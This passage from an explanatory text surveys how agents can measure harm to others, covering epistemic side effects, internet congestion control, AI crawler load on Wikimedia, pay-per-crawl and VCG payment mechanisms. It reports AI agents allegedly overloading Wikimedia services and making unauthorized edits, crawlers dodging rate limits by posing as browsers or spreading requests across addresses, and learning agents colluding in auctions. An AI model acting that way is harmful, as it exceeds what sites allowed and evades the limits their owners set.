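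In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title's term for such changes to what others know or believe. An agent may create false beliefs by saying something untrue, by doing something that others misread, or by changing the world without anyone noticing. It may also leave people ignorant, for example by moving objects to places they don't know about. Even true information can do harm. In their example, a shopping mall is open during a pandemic, but Bob believes it is closed. If his virtual assistant tells him only that it is open, he may go there and get infected.

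To include these effects, Klassen and colleagues make the affected agent's value depend on what that agent has seen. In the expected-value rule, V(s′) becomes V(h, s′), where h is the history of the affected agent's observations. This history determines which actions the affected agent will choose, and the situation s′ determines their results.

They tried this in a simulated kitchen where a human couldn't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The robot needed cooking utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and the human would later look for one or the other. The table shows how much reward the human lost under three versions of the robot.

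| Situation | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot allows for what the human can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Robot may knock over a "Wet Floor" sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot may leave a cupboard of expired food open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

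The robot that assumed the human could see everything put all the items in the cupboard that would be quickest to reach for someone who knew where to look. The robot that allowed for the human's limited view put each item back where it had found it. This protected even the human who checked only one cupboard, which the robot hadn't expected anyone to do. Putting things back is a good policy for an agent with a poor model of other people's beliefs, because whatever they correctly believed about where things were stays true.

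Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand, and the robot gave the human's prospects about four times the weight of its own reward. They suggest that a robot could learn the distribution over value functions through some form of inverse reinforcement learning, though it would have to infer both beliefs and preferences from the same behaviour. For example, a person who walks past the spare hook may not need the key, or may not know it is there.

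The formula counts a false belief only if it reduces the reward the human later collects. Someone who wrongly believes the key is on its usual hook, but never goes to fetch it, loses no reward. Klassen and colleagues think a designer might want to penalise false beliefs in their own right, which would require the robot to model beliefs explicitly. The robot would also need a way to tell which false beliefs are acceptable, since few people object when parents tell their children about the tooth fairy.

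## A program using other people's networks and servers: delay, refusals and prices as signals

Unlike the workshop robot, which needed a list of what the next user might want, a computer sending data across the internet works without one. It shares cables with strangers' computers and has no information about how many there are or what they are doing. Since the late 1980s, its software has still had to limit how much it slows them down. The software does this by monitoring the shared equipment, whose behavior depends on everyone's combined traffic.

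### How congestion reaches a sender

A sender cuts its data into packets, and machines called routers pass them from link to link. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, they wait in a queue. The receiver confirms the packets it gets, so the sender can time the round trip and notice when it grows longer. Once the queue is full, the router drops packets, and the sender can detect the loss from gaps in the confirmations. Some routers also mark packets while the queue still has room, and the receiver reports the marks to the sender.

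Under Reno, an early and influential set of rules for controlling a sender's rate, the sender speeds up a little after each round trip without a loss and roughly halves its rate when it detects one.

If a queue adds 200 milliseconds to the sender's own packets, it adds about as much to everyone else's packets in that queue. That delay could ruin a stranger's online game but make no difference to an overnight backup, and the sender can't see which is in the queue. The signals can also be false alarms. On a wireless link, for example, radio interference can destroy packets even when there is no queue.

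### A price for each link

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) showed in *Rate control in communication networks* that senders who follow simple rules can settle on the best joint use of a network without knowing one another's utilities. They do this by responding to a price for each link, which rises when senders want more than the link can carry and falls when capacity is left over.

Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 10. At a rate of x, the first sender's utility is ln x and the second's is 4 ln x. An extra unit is worth 1/x to the first and 4/x to the second. Each sender increases its rate until an extra unit is worth no more than the price p, so they choose rates of 1/p and 4/p.

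| Price | First sender's rate | Second sender's rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

At a price of 0.25, the senders want twice what the link can carry, and at 1 they use only half of it. At 0.5, they want exactly what it can carry. An extra unit of capacity is worth 0.5 to each sender at that price, so shifting capacity between them can't raise their total utility. That total is about 9.0, compared with 8.0 if they split the link equally.

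The price is also an estimate of the cost a sender imposes on others. Because the link is full, the first sender can send 0.01 more only if the second sends 0.01 less, which costs the second 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The first sender can calculate this from the price alone, and the calculation would be the same if it shared the link with a thousand senders it knew nothing about. If its data crossed several links, it would add their prices.

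This works only for small changes. If the first sender went from 2 to 6, the second would drop from 8 to 4. Multiplying that drop by the price gives a cost of 4 × 0.5 = 2, but the second sender would lose 4 ln 2, or about 2.8.

The link doesn't need to send out bills to communicate its price, because packet marks can do the job. In one of the rules that Kelly and colleagues analysed, each sender has an amount it is willing to pay per second and adjusts its rate like this:

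change in rate = κ × (willingness to pay − rate × price)

The constant κ sets how fast the rate adjusts. The share of packets that come back marked can serve as the price. The rate rises steadily while there are few marks and falls in proportion to the marks received, much as in TCP Reno. If the two senders' willingness to pay is 1 and 4, their rates settle at 2 and 8, respectively.

According to *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a list of research summaries from ICIR, the theory assumes that utility is a concave function of the rate, which means that each extra unit is worth no more than the last. A video call that runs well at a rate of 2 and freezes at 1.9 violates this assumption. Its user loses nothing as the rate falls to 2 and nearly everything just below that, so no single price per unit describes the loss.

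The senders also have to lose something when they pay. If marks cost nothing, the first sender could behave as if its utility were 4 ln x too. Both would then get a rate of 5, so the first would gain about 0.9 and the second would lose about 1.9. If the first sender really had to pay, its bill would rise from 1 to 4, and pretending would no longer be worthwhile. (Another way to find prices is to ask participants to report what they stand to lose, which creates its own temptations to exaggerate.)

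On the real internet, senders rarely pay for the congestion they cause, and their software determines how they respond to it. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, in *Contracts*, describe these programs as implicitly communicating fair shares through signals, since they can't directly observe a link's capacity or the traffic competing for it. Reno, for instance, sends at a rate proportional to 1/√(loss rate), so quadrupling the loss rate halves the sending rate, whether the traffic is a surgeon's video link or a game download. Someone trying to infer what users want from how their computers respond to congestion, as the merging car did with braking, would mostly learn which formula the programmers chose.

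### Harm compared with running alone

Programs respond differently to the same signals, so engineers need a way to decide whether a new one is safe to release alongside existing ones. The traditional test is whether it shares a link equally with them. *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) objects that Jain's index, the usual measure of equal sharing, ignores who gets the larger share. If two senders on a 100-megabit link get 90 and 10, the index is 0.61 whichever share the newcomer gets, although the existing sender has reason to complain only if the newcomer gets the 90.

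They proposed measuring harm instead, defined as the share of its solo performance that a connection loses when another joins. If x is the connection's performance alone and y its performance when sharing, the harm is (x − y)/x for any measure where more is better. In their example, Alice is on a video call when her roommate Charlie starts a large file transfer.

| Alice's call | Alone | With Charlie's transfer | Harm |
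|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (megabits per second) | 15 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Delay (milliseconds) | 40 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Jitter, or variation in delay (milliseconds) | 10 | 15 | 0.33 |

Lower delay and jitter are better, so harm for each is (y − x)/y. Dividing by y, the new, worse value, keeps harm between 0 and 1.

The baseline here is having the link to oneself. One clear advantage is that a connection that only ever uses a tenth of the link is not harmed when a newcomer takes the other nine tenths. But the baseline is very generous, like the courteous car's baseline of an empty road. When two large transfers share a link equally, each causes the other a harm of 0.5, yet nobody would ban either for it.

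Ware and colleagues therefore compare the harm a new program does to existing traffic with the harm that traffic already does to itself, and the new program may do no more than that. They argue that this limit respects preferences the designers of the existing programs have expressed indirectly. If those designers accepted longer delays whenever two of their own connections shared a link, they can hardly object to the same delay from somebody else's connection.

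Ware and colleagues considered three precise rules for applying this principle. The loosest lets a new program do as much harm as the worst existing workload does, but then one rare kind of traffic that starves everything else would entitle every newcomer to do the same. The strictest lets a new program do no more harm than the old one would have done in the same job. Suppose the old program gives large transfers 75% of a link and small ones 25%. A small transfer using a new program could then never take more than 25% either, which would make an existing unfairness permanent. Ware and colleagues prefer a compromise that lets the newcomer do as much harm as the old program would do or suffer in its place, whichever is greater.

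These rules need experiments, because a sender in the middle of a transfer doesn't know how fast a stranger's connection would be if it weren't sending. According to the slides for *Beyond fairness* (2022), an early evaluation of the harm measure, measuring harm takes more experimental data than Jain's index. The idea has since reached the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. In its 2025 guidance, the task force asks whether a proposed program could do more harm than those it has already standardised.

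Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refined the measure in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* by subtracting the harm that equal sharing would cause, which is 33% when a third connection joins two and 25% when a fourth joins three. They then tested versions of BBR, Google's congestion-control program, against Cubic, an older alternative. In one test, a single BBR connection competed with five Cubic connections on a slow link, and the harm to Cubic fell from 0.68 with the first version of BBR to 0.09 with the third.

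The improvement was uneven, and its size depended on the time of measurement. In another setting, a Cubic connection competing with two of the newer BBR connections averaged 22.7 megabits per second over a three-minute run, but only 4.2 once the rates had settled. A long Cubic transfer sometimes took almost as long to recover from short bursts of the third version of BBR as from bursts of the first. A sender that stopped counting harm when its own transfer ended would miss that delay.

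The measure also leaves out how much the lost performance mattered. A drop from 15 to 10 megabits per second doesn't affect Alice's call if it looks perfect at 5, but ruins it if she needs 12. The throughput harm is 0.33 in both cases. Ware and colleagues allow for measures of the user's experience, such as how often a video pauses, but somebody has to choose the measure and collect the data. Whoever runs the audits proposed in Philip, Seshan and colleagues' *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* might do this, since the audits would check how popular services affect others on a shared connection.

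### Signals from a busy website

Congestion control protects links, but a website can run out of processing power while its links are nearly empty. AI companies gather training data with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, and AI agents also fetch pages while they work on a task. Crawlers and agents both have to use a website's replies to estimate how much strain they put on it.

Each reply begins with a three-digit status code. The code 200 means success, 429 means the visitor has sent too many requests, and 503 means the service is temporarily unavailable. A 429 or 503 reply can include a Retry-After line that gives a waiting time or a date. Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers should avoid, but obeying it is voluntary.

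| Signal | Usual cause | Why it is a poor measure of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Busy server | Distance or a complicated page also slows replies |
| 429 | Visitor exceeded a limit | The owner may set low limits for strangers even when the server is idle |
| 503 | Overload or maintenance | Other visitors may already be having trouble |
| Retry-After | The owner's chosen waiting time | The time is often a fixed setting |
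| robots.txt | The owner's wishes | The owner may care about copyright or search results instead of load |

A simple politeness rule is for a crawler to wait ten times as long as the last page took to load before requesting another. If a page takes 0.2 seconds, the crawler waits 2 seconds, and if it takes 1 second, the crawler waits 10. The crawler therefore keeps one server process busy about 9% of the time, and it slows down when the site does. But the rule applies to each crawler separately, so if an operator runs a thousand of them on the same site, together they keep about 90 processes busy.

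A crawler can also cut itself off from the signals. Limits usually apply to each internet address, so a crawler that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses may never receive a 429. It then has less information about the strain it causes than a crawler using one address, though it may be causing far more.

### What crawlers cost Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia and its sister sites, has published some of the best figures on this strain. It keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers. Requests for other pages go to a core data centre, which costs more. Human readers mostly request the same popular pages, but crawlers request everything, including pages nobody has opened for months.

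Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both shares describe the same pool of requests, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The team arrived at the 65% by checking which visitors ran the JavaScript in Wikimedia's pages, as a browser normally would. They also found that bandwidth for downloading images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots.

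That growth in bot traffic used up much of the spare capacity Wikimedia keeps for sudden rushes of readers. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of one of his presidential debates, which doubled Wikimedia's normal network traffic. Some of its connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. A crawler that downloaded images on a quiet day in November would have received quick replies, since the slowdown came weeks later and affected readers.

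Some of the expense was avoidable, though people disagreed about who should have avoided it. When Wikipedia's community newspaper reprinted the article, an editor called HaeB commented that anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which strains the servers far less than fetching pages one by one. But the 144 million media files had had no public bulk download for over a decade. HaeB also quoted the policy in which Wikimedia asked robots to keep media downloads below 25 megabits per second. At that speed a crawler gets about 270 gigabytes a day, so if the files average 4 megabytes, copying them all would take nearly six years. Mueller replied that bots also scraped material that Wikimedia did offer in bulk, probably because their operators preferred tools that worked on any site.

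By March 2026, Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). Search engines' crawlers traditionally slowed down when a server returned errors. Many newer crawlers send requests as fast as they can, pose as ordinary browsers and route their traffic through people's home connections. A better estimate of the harm would not change how these crawlers behave, because they already ignore the estimate they have.

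The Wikimedia Foundation's October 2026 statement, *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, attributed millions of automated requests to AI agents that the Foundation believes OpenAI operated. The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches a large database of facts. The Foundation thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not independently verified the link.

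During the outage, half of all outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites Wikimedia's incident report. A time-out is a visible warning, though an agent can't tell whether the service is overloaded or its own query is too complicated. An answer based on old data would probably have looked like any other successful answer.

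Figures for the web as a whole are less reliable. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) takes its 13% figure from 51Degrees, a company that detects bots for its customers. 51Degrees also found that visits from AI bots that harvest content rose more than 60% in a year. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers* (Montti, 2026) cites a 300% surge in automated traffic, a broader category than AI bots. Even if these figures are accurate, they count visits, and Wikimedia's experience shows that one visit can cost much more to serve than another.

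### When a fast reply hides a loss

A crawler can't know whether a page is cached before requesting it, though some servers include this information in their replies. A page's popularity is only a rough guide. The Wikimedia Foundation's slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explain that during a big event, such as the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, editors keep changing the article that many people are reading. Each edit makes the cached copy out of date, so even the busiest page on the site may have to be generated again in the core data centre.

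A site can also stay fast by spending money. Suppose it automatically rents an extra server for €0.50 an hour for every 100 requests per second above its normal traffic. A crawler that adds 300 requests per second for ten hours costs it €15, while every page still arrives in 0.2 seconds. A crawler that used delay to measure harm would estimate the cost at zero. Like the neighbour with his rubber mounts, the site has paid for protection, and the crawler can't see the bill. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes a similar complaint about AI agents in general from Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, who said Wikimedia is "already paying for costs that come with the increased activity".

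A crawler can harm a site while putting hardly any load on its servers. A search engine's crawler and an AI company's crawler may fetch the same cached page at the same trivial expense to the site. But the search engine sends readers back to the site, while a chatbot may answer their questions well enough that they never visit. Wikimedia's human page views fell by 8% in a year, according to Daily Dot's *It's really not fair*, and Wikimedia attributed the drop to changes in how people search. Because Wikimedia's editors and donors start out as readers, losing readers could eventually hurt it more than the server bills, and a crawler could not detect that harm from status codes.

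### Paying for each page

A price can include losses that delay doesn't reveal. The web has had a status code for requesting payment, 402 or "Payment Required", since the 1990s, but sites hardly used it until recently. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a test version of a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, it gets a 402 and a price, and can repeat the request with a promise to pay. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site's owner, who sets a single price per request for the whole site.

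A crawler's operator can use this price without estimating the owner's cost. The crawler buys a page if it is worth more to the operator than the price, so at €1 per thousand pages it buys any page worth more than €0.001. This is a cost-benefit gate that uses the owner's price in place of an estimated cost, but the price may be far from the real cost.

| A thousand requests for | Price | Cost to the site and its readers |
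|---|---|---|
| Cached pages at a quiet time | €1 | €0.02 |
| Rarely read pages at a quiet time | €1 | €0.40 |
| Any pages during a rush that slows readers down | €1 | €5 |

An operator who gains €0.50 per thousand pages doesn't crawl, even at quiet times when the crawl would do more good than harm. One who gains €3 pays and crawls during the rush, when it does more harm than good. A link price would have risen during the rush and fallen afterwards, because it follows the shortage of capacity from moment to moment.

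An owner who knows their costs will rarely charge less than an average request costs them, so the price is a rough upper limit on that average cost. The actual cost may be much lower, because owners also charge for the value of what they publish, and an owner with unique material can charge a lot for a page that costs almost nothing to send. The price also doesn't have to cover other people's losses, such as those of readers who wait longer because of a crawler and receive none of the payment.

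An agent can learn even less from a price of zero. Wikimedia lets anyone read its pages for free because that is its purpose, although it asks companies that want large amounts of data to use a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise. When they don't, donors cover the difference, according to Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. He said in an interview quoted by Daily Dot that donors "aren't donating to subsidize Sam Altman".

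## Learning agents that must report what an action costs them: payments that reward the truth

A crawler's operator could ask the website's owner what a crawl costs, just as the delivery van's driver could ring the neighbour's bell and ask. Asking can reveal losses that never show up in anyone's behaviour, such as the shaking in the neighbour's house. But an affected agent usually gains if others believe its loss is large.

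Suppose three agents share a computer. Agent 1 would gain 10 by running a large job tonight. The job would slow the other two down, so agent 2 would lose 4 and agent 3 would lose 3. The job should run, since the gain of 10 is more than the total loss of 7. But if the computer's operator just asks agents 2 and 3 what they would lose, agent 2 can avoid its loss by claiming 20, because the operator will then block the job and there is no penalty for exaggerating.

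Compensation doesn't solve the problem. If the operator makes agent 1 pay everyone the loss they report, agent 2 can claim 6.9, which keeps the total just below 10. The job then runs, and agent 2 collects 2.9 more than it lost.

### Paying for a changed decision

Economists call a set of rules that turns reports into a joint decision and payments a mechanism. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which takes its name from three economists who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, makes truthful reporting the best policy. Each agent reports a value for every possible decision, with losses as negative numbers. The mechanism takes the decision with the highest total. Each agent then pays

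payment = highest total the others could have had − total the others get from the decision taken

Both totals come from the other agents' reports. This is called the pivot payment because an agent pays only if its presence changes the decision.

If everyone tells the truth, the job runs. Without agent 1, the job would not run and the others' total would be 0. With the job, their total is −7, so agent 1 pays 7 and keeps 3 of its gain of 10. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing, because the job would still run if either one were absent.

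| Losses reported by agents 2 and 3 | Decision | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 (the truth) | Run | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 and 3 | Block | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 6.9 and 3 | Run | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 6 | Block | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 and 20 | Block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, agent 2 claims 20 and gets the job blocked. Without agent 2, the others would have had 10 − 3 = 7, so agent 2 pays 7 to avoid a loss of 4.

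The proof that no lie can do better takes only a few lines. After paying, an agent is left with

its true value for the decision + the others' reported total for that decision − the highest total the others could have had

The agent can't affect the last term, which depends only on the others' reports, so it wants the decision that maximises the sum of the first two. The mechanism maximises the agent's *reported* value plus the others' reported total. If the agent reports its true value, these two sums are identical, so the mechanism picks the decision the agent would have picked, even if all the others are lying.

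The pivot payment is an estimate of the cost an acting agent imposes on others, and the mechanism allows the action only if its benefit exceeds that cost, with both weighted equally. The cost is measured against a world without the acting agent, a baseline Sun and colleagues considered very generous when they used it for the courteous car.

The proof shows that the truth is never worse than a lie, but some lies do equally well, so the mechanism can reach the right decision and still produce the wrong figure for the harm. In the third row, agent 2 claims 6.9 instead of 4. The decision stays the same and agent 2 still pays nothing, but agent 1's bill rises from 7 to 9.9. If agent 2 competes with agent 1, it might like that result, but it would need a good idea of agent 1's gain, because a slightly higher claim would block the job and leave agent 2 with a bill of 7.

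The reports also have to be in money or some other common unit, so a rich agent can outbid a poor one that would suffer more.

### Losers who get nothing

When the job runs, agent 2 loses 4 and agent 3 loses 3, and neither receives any of the 7 that agent 1 pays. The operator can't divide the money according to their reports without giving them a reason to exaggerate again. They would stay out of the scheme if doing so kept the job off their computer.

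Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, restate the standard theorem that nobody ends up below zero by taking part in a VCG mechanism with pivot payments. The theorem requires all values to be zero or more, so it doesn't cover harms, which are negative values. A designer could meet this condition by assigning agent 2 a value of 0 if the job runs and 4 if it doesn't. The decision and the payments stay the same, and nobody ends up below zero, but only because zero now represents a night on which agent 2 suffers the harm.

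The victim may even have to make the pivot payment. In the second version of the lorry story, moving the lorries to the road is worth 5 to the shop and costs the neighbour 9. If both report truthfully, the lorries stay in the lane and the neighbour pays 5 to avoid the harm. Ng and colleagues find the same oddity in a sale, where an owner who values an item more than the buyer does has to pay to keep it.

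One of their remedies is to require that nobody pays if things stay as they are. With the shared computer, agent 1 still pays 7 when the job runs, while agent 2 receives 7 and agent 3 receives 6. Each agent ends up 3 better off than without the job and still does best by reporting truthfully. But the operator collects 7 and pays out 13, so somebody else has to supply the missing 6. A well-known impossibility result shows that no general method avoids this kind of shortfall, even when just two parties are bargaining over a single trade.

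### Collusion and false names

The proof covers one agent lying alone. If agents 2 and 3 both claim 20, the mechanism blocks the job and charges neither of them. Either claim alone would have blocked the job, so neither agent changed the decision by itself. They avoid losses of 4 and 3, while agent 1 misses out on the 3 it would have kept.

Agents 2 and 3 are safer overstating their costs by a lot than by a little. If both claim 6, each pays 4, so agent 2 breaks even and agent 3 loses. If both claim 10 or more, they pay nothing, and neither has a reason to back out because the other's claim alone is enough to block the job.

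A single agent can do the same with two accounts. If agent 2 registers twice and claims a loss of 20 under each name, it blocks the job without paying.

The acting agent can use this trick too, with worse results for everyone else. Suppose agent 1 opens two accounts and reports a gain of 10 from each. Either report alone exceeds the others' losses of 7, so removing one account would not change the decision, and neither account pays. Agent 1 could then run a job worth only 1 to it while the others lose 7. A program can open accounts easily, so an operator who relies on these payments needs a way to check who is behind each report.

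### Charging agents at every step

Most harm comes from a series of actions, but the one-shot mechanism handles only a single decision. Ng and colleagues propose a protocol that runs the mechanism at every step. Each agent reports a value for every combination of actions the agents could take. The mechanism chooses the combination with the highest total value, the agents receive their rewards, and each makes its pivot payment. An agent tries to maximise its rewards minus its payments over the whole run. It no longer chooses its own actions and can influence them only through its reports.

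At each step, an agent has to report more than its immediate gain or loss. In one of the paper's examples, a factory makes one unit of a perishable product at each of two steps. Agents A, B and C each want only one unit, and value it at 100, 80 and 60 respectively. C arrives only in time for the second unit. A and B will therefore get one unit each, but whichever of them waits for the second unit has to outbid C and pay 60.

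| | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports ignore future payments, A goes first | 100 | 20 |
| Reports ignore future payments, B goes first | 40 | 80 |
| Reports include future payments, either goes first | 40 | 20 |

If the agents report only the value of the product, B can falsely claim that going first is worth 81 instead of 80, which breaks the tie and raises B's result from 20 to 80. If they also subtract expected future payments from their reports, whoever goes first also pays 60, so B gains nothing by going first. But the agents then pay 120 in total instead of 60.

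With such reports, telling the truth is each agent's best policy as long as all the others are truthful. This guarantee is weaker than the one-shot guarantee, which holds whatever the others do. It also requires every agent to know how the environment works and what it will have to pay later. Since those payments depend on the other agents' values, an agent must predict their private information to report its own loss correctly. Ng and colleagues call these assumptions extreme and suggest that real agents learn to predict their rewards and payments from experience.

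An honest agent may also overlook a loss beyond its planning horizon. In another example from the paper, two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel with treasure at the far end, 100 steps away. An agent that plans only 50 steps ahead reports a value of zero for entering. It would also report zero for a harm 100 steps away, so the acting agent would not be charged for it.

Ng and colleagues argue that such a protocol could restrain even the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. As the damage grew, the other agents' reported losses would eventually exceed the value of more paperclips, and the mechanism would stop production. This works only if the agents have roughly comparable standing, because an agent whose reported values far exceed everyone else's gets whatever it wants. Ng and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can impose the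 protocol on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose.

### Two refineries and 15,000 permits

To show how learning agents respond to such payments, Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries that earn $0.20 on each litre of fuel and can make up to 100 million litres a day. The second refinery emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first for the same output. If pollution is free, both run at full capacity and together emit about 303,000 tons a day. If they pay $190 per ton, the paper's estimate of the damage, they cut their emissions to about 28,700 tons.

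The third option was to cap emissions at 15,000 tons and sell that many permits each day, in five lots of 3,000. The higher bidder won each lot and paid the other's bid, as in a VCG mechanism with one item for sale.

At first, both refineries bid the full profit they would make from each lot. The first lot was worth $8.4 million to the cleaner refinery and $6.1 million to the dirtier one, so the cleaner refinery won and paid $6.1 million. It ended the day with 9,000 permits and a profit of $3.1 million. The dirtier refinery, which waited and bought when lots were cheaper, made $5.3 million from 6,000 permits. Bidding the full value made the cleaner refinery pay far too much for the first lot, although it is the best policy in a single auction.

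Ng and colleagues then replaced these fixed rules with two programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to choose among 170 possible bids. The programs could see only how many permits each refinery held.

| How the refineries bid | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Full value of each lot | About $750 |
| Learned, rewarded for own profit | About $100 |
| Learned, rewarded for joint profit | $0 |
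| Learned, rewarded for own profit and the other's losses | Around $550 |

The programs rewarded for joint profit learned to take turns. Both bid zero for the first lot and let chance decide the winner, who then let the other have the second lot. Together they made $19.5 million a day without exchanging any messages. Their cooperation isn't surprising, given their reward. The second row is more worrying because each program was rewarded only for its own profit, and the price still fell by more than 80%. Each refinery made about $9 million.

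The programs in the last row sometimes bid more than a lot was worth. In one case, the cleaner refinery lost $0.9 million on a lot because the other refinery would have made over $4 million if it had won. The proof of truthfulness assumes that agents care only about their own results, but these programs also gained from each other's losses.

Each setting had only two learners, and all the experiments used the same random seed, so the exact prices don't mean much. Collusion reduced what the refineries paid but didn't increase pollution, because the cap stayed at 15,000 tons. The price is a poor estimate of the harm in all four rows, because even an honest bid measures what a permit is worth to the other refinery. The people who suffer from the emissions never bid, and only the cap, which somebody else has to choose, protects them.

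Ng and colleagues also adapt a mechanism that Csóka and colleagues proposed in 2024 to prevent collusion. It keeps a forecast of each agent's total earnings. If one agent's report lowers another's forecast, the reporting agent pays the other the difference, and if the report raises the forecast, the other pays the reporting agent, so the payments add up to zero. An agent that always tells the truth can expect to earn the amount originally forecast for it, whatever lies the others agree on.

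This protection has two limits. The original forecast already includes any harm the best joint plan causes, so agent 2 would still lose 4 when the job runs. To calculate the forecasts, whoever runs the mechanism must also know or learn every agent's values, which the reports were supposed to provide.

### Agents that have to learn their own losses

So far, agent 2 has known that the job would cost it 4. A real program might learn this cost only by running alongside the job many times, because the slowdown also depends on its own workload that night. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues studied this problem in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020). One such setting is cloud computing, where a customer learns what a service level is worth only by using it. In each round, the mechanism chooses an outcome and charges the agents. Each agent then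 experiences a noisy result and reports it, truthfully or not.

Repeating the mechanism gives agents many more chances to manipulate it. An agent may accept losses in early rounds to distort later decisions. The mechanism may also misestimate how much an honest agent values an outcome and charge the agent more than the outcome is worth to it.

Pivot payments are especially hard to learn. Agent 1's payment depends on how well the other agents could have done without agent 1, and the best decision for them may be one that the mechanism would otherwise never take. For example, if the job runs every night, there is no data on how well the others would do on a night without it.

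Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm therefore works in blocks. At the start of each block, every agent tries every option once, free of charge. The mechanism then uses the trial results so far to choose outcomes and payments for the rest of the block. This second phase gets longer over time. If the trials take ten rounds, for example, it lasts eight rounds in the first block and 83 in the hundredth.

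They measure success by regret, the total shortfall compared with a VCG mechanism that knew everyone's values from the start. They track it separately for the agents, the seller and everyone together. Over T rounds, the largest of these shortfalls grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), and they prove that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly, even if every agent is honest. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in many simpler learning problems.

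The total an agent can gain by lying also grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round shrinks toward zero. The mechanism must learn only from the free trials for this guarantee to hold whatever the other agents do. If it learns from all rounds, it wastes less data and honest agents risk smaller losses, but the guarantee covers an agent only when the others report consistently, as truthful agents would. An agent that already knows its values can state them at the start, and it never gains by lying if the mechanism learns only from the trials.

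The limit on what an agent can gain by lying can take a very long time to become small. Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten agents competing for one item over 3,000 rounds. With those settings, their formula gives a worst-case limit of more than 6,000 in total, although the item is worth only 2,700 over those rounds to the agent that values it most. The average limit per round would fall below a tenth of the item's value per round only after more than a hundred million rounds. Real gains may be much smaller, but the simulation didn't measure them because all its agents were honest.

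The free trials are harder to justify when the reports concern harm. The theory assumes that all values lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can't lose anything in a trial it doesn't pay for. On the shared computer, the operator would have to run the job on some nights just to measure the harm, which agents 2 and 3 would bear. Even one trial may be unjustified if the harm can't be undone.

*Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to situations that change as the mechanism acts. The payment now depends on the best long-term policy for a world without agent 1, a policy the mechanism never carries out. Ordinary trial and error concentrates on policies that look promising and would reveal little about this one, so Lyu and colleagues add a separate phase that explores widely and ignores rewards. Regret again grows roughly with T^(2/3),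 and they prove that this rate is the best possible. Their method assumes that rewards and changes in the situation depend linearly on known features, and that the situation restarts after every episode. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) drops the restart assumption, which suits a shared computer better because a backlog from one night carries over to the next.

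*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers a mechanism that learns agents' costs from their feedback. With high probability, the error in the learned costs limits how much an agent can gain from false feedback, so learning the costs more accurately also gives agents less reason to lie.

### Language models as bidders

AI agents based on language models increasingly use shared standards to exchange messages and delegate tasks, but these standards don't reward honesty. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested how such agents bid in a VCG auction. Three agents each received a private value for an item, such as 40, 65 or 90, and sent a sealed bid. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. The researchers ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, both much weaker than the strongest models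 of 2026.

The right agent won every time. With the larger model, the winner always bid exactly 90. With the smaller one, winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one in 30 was exactly truthful. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to language models.

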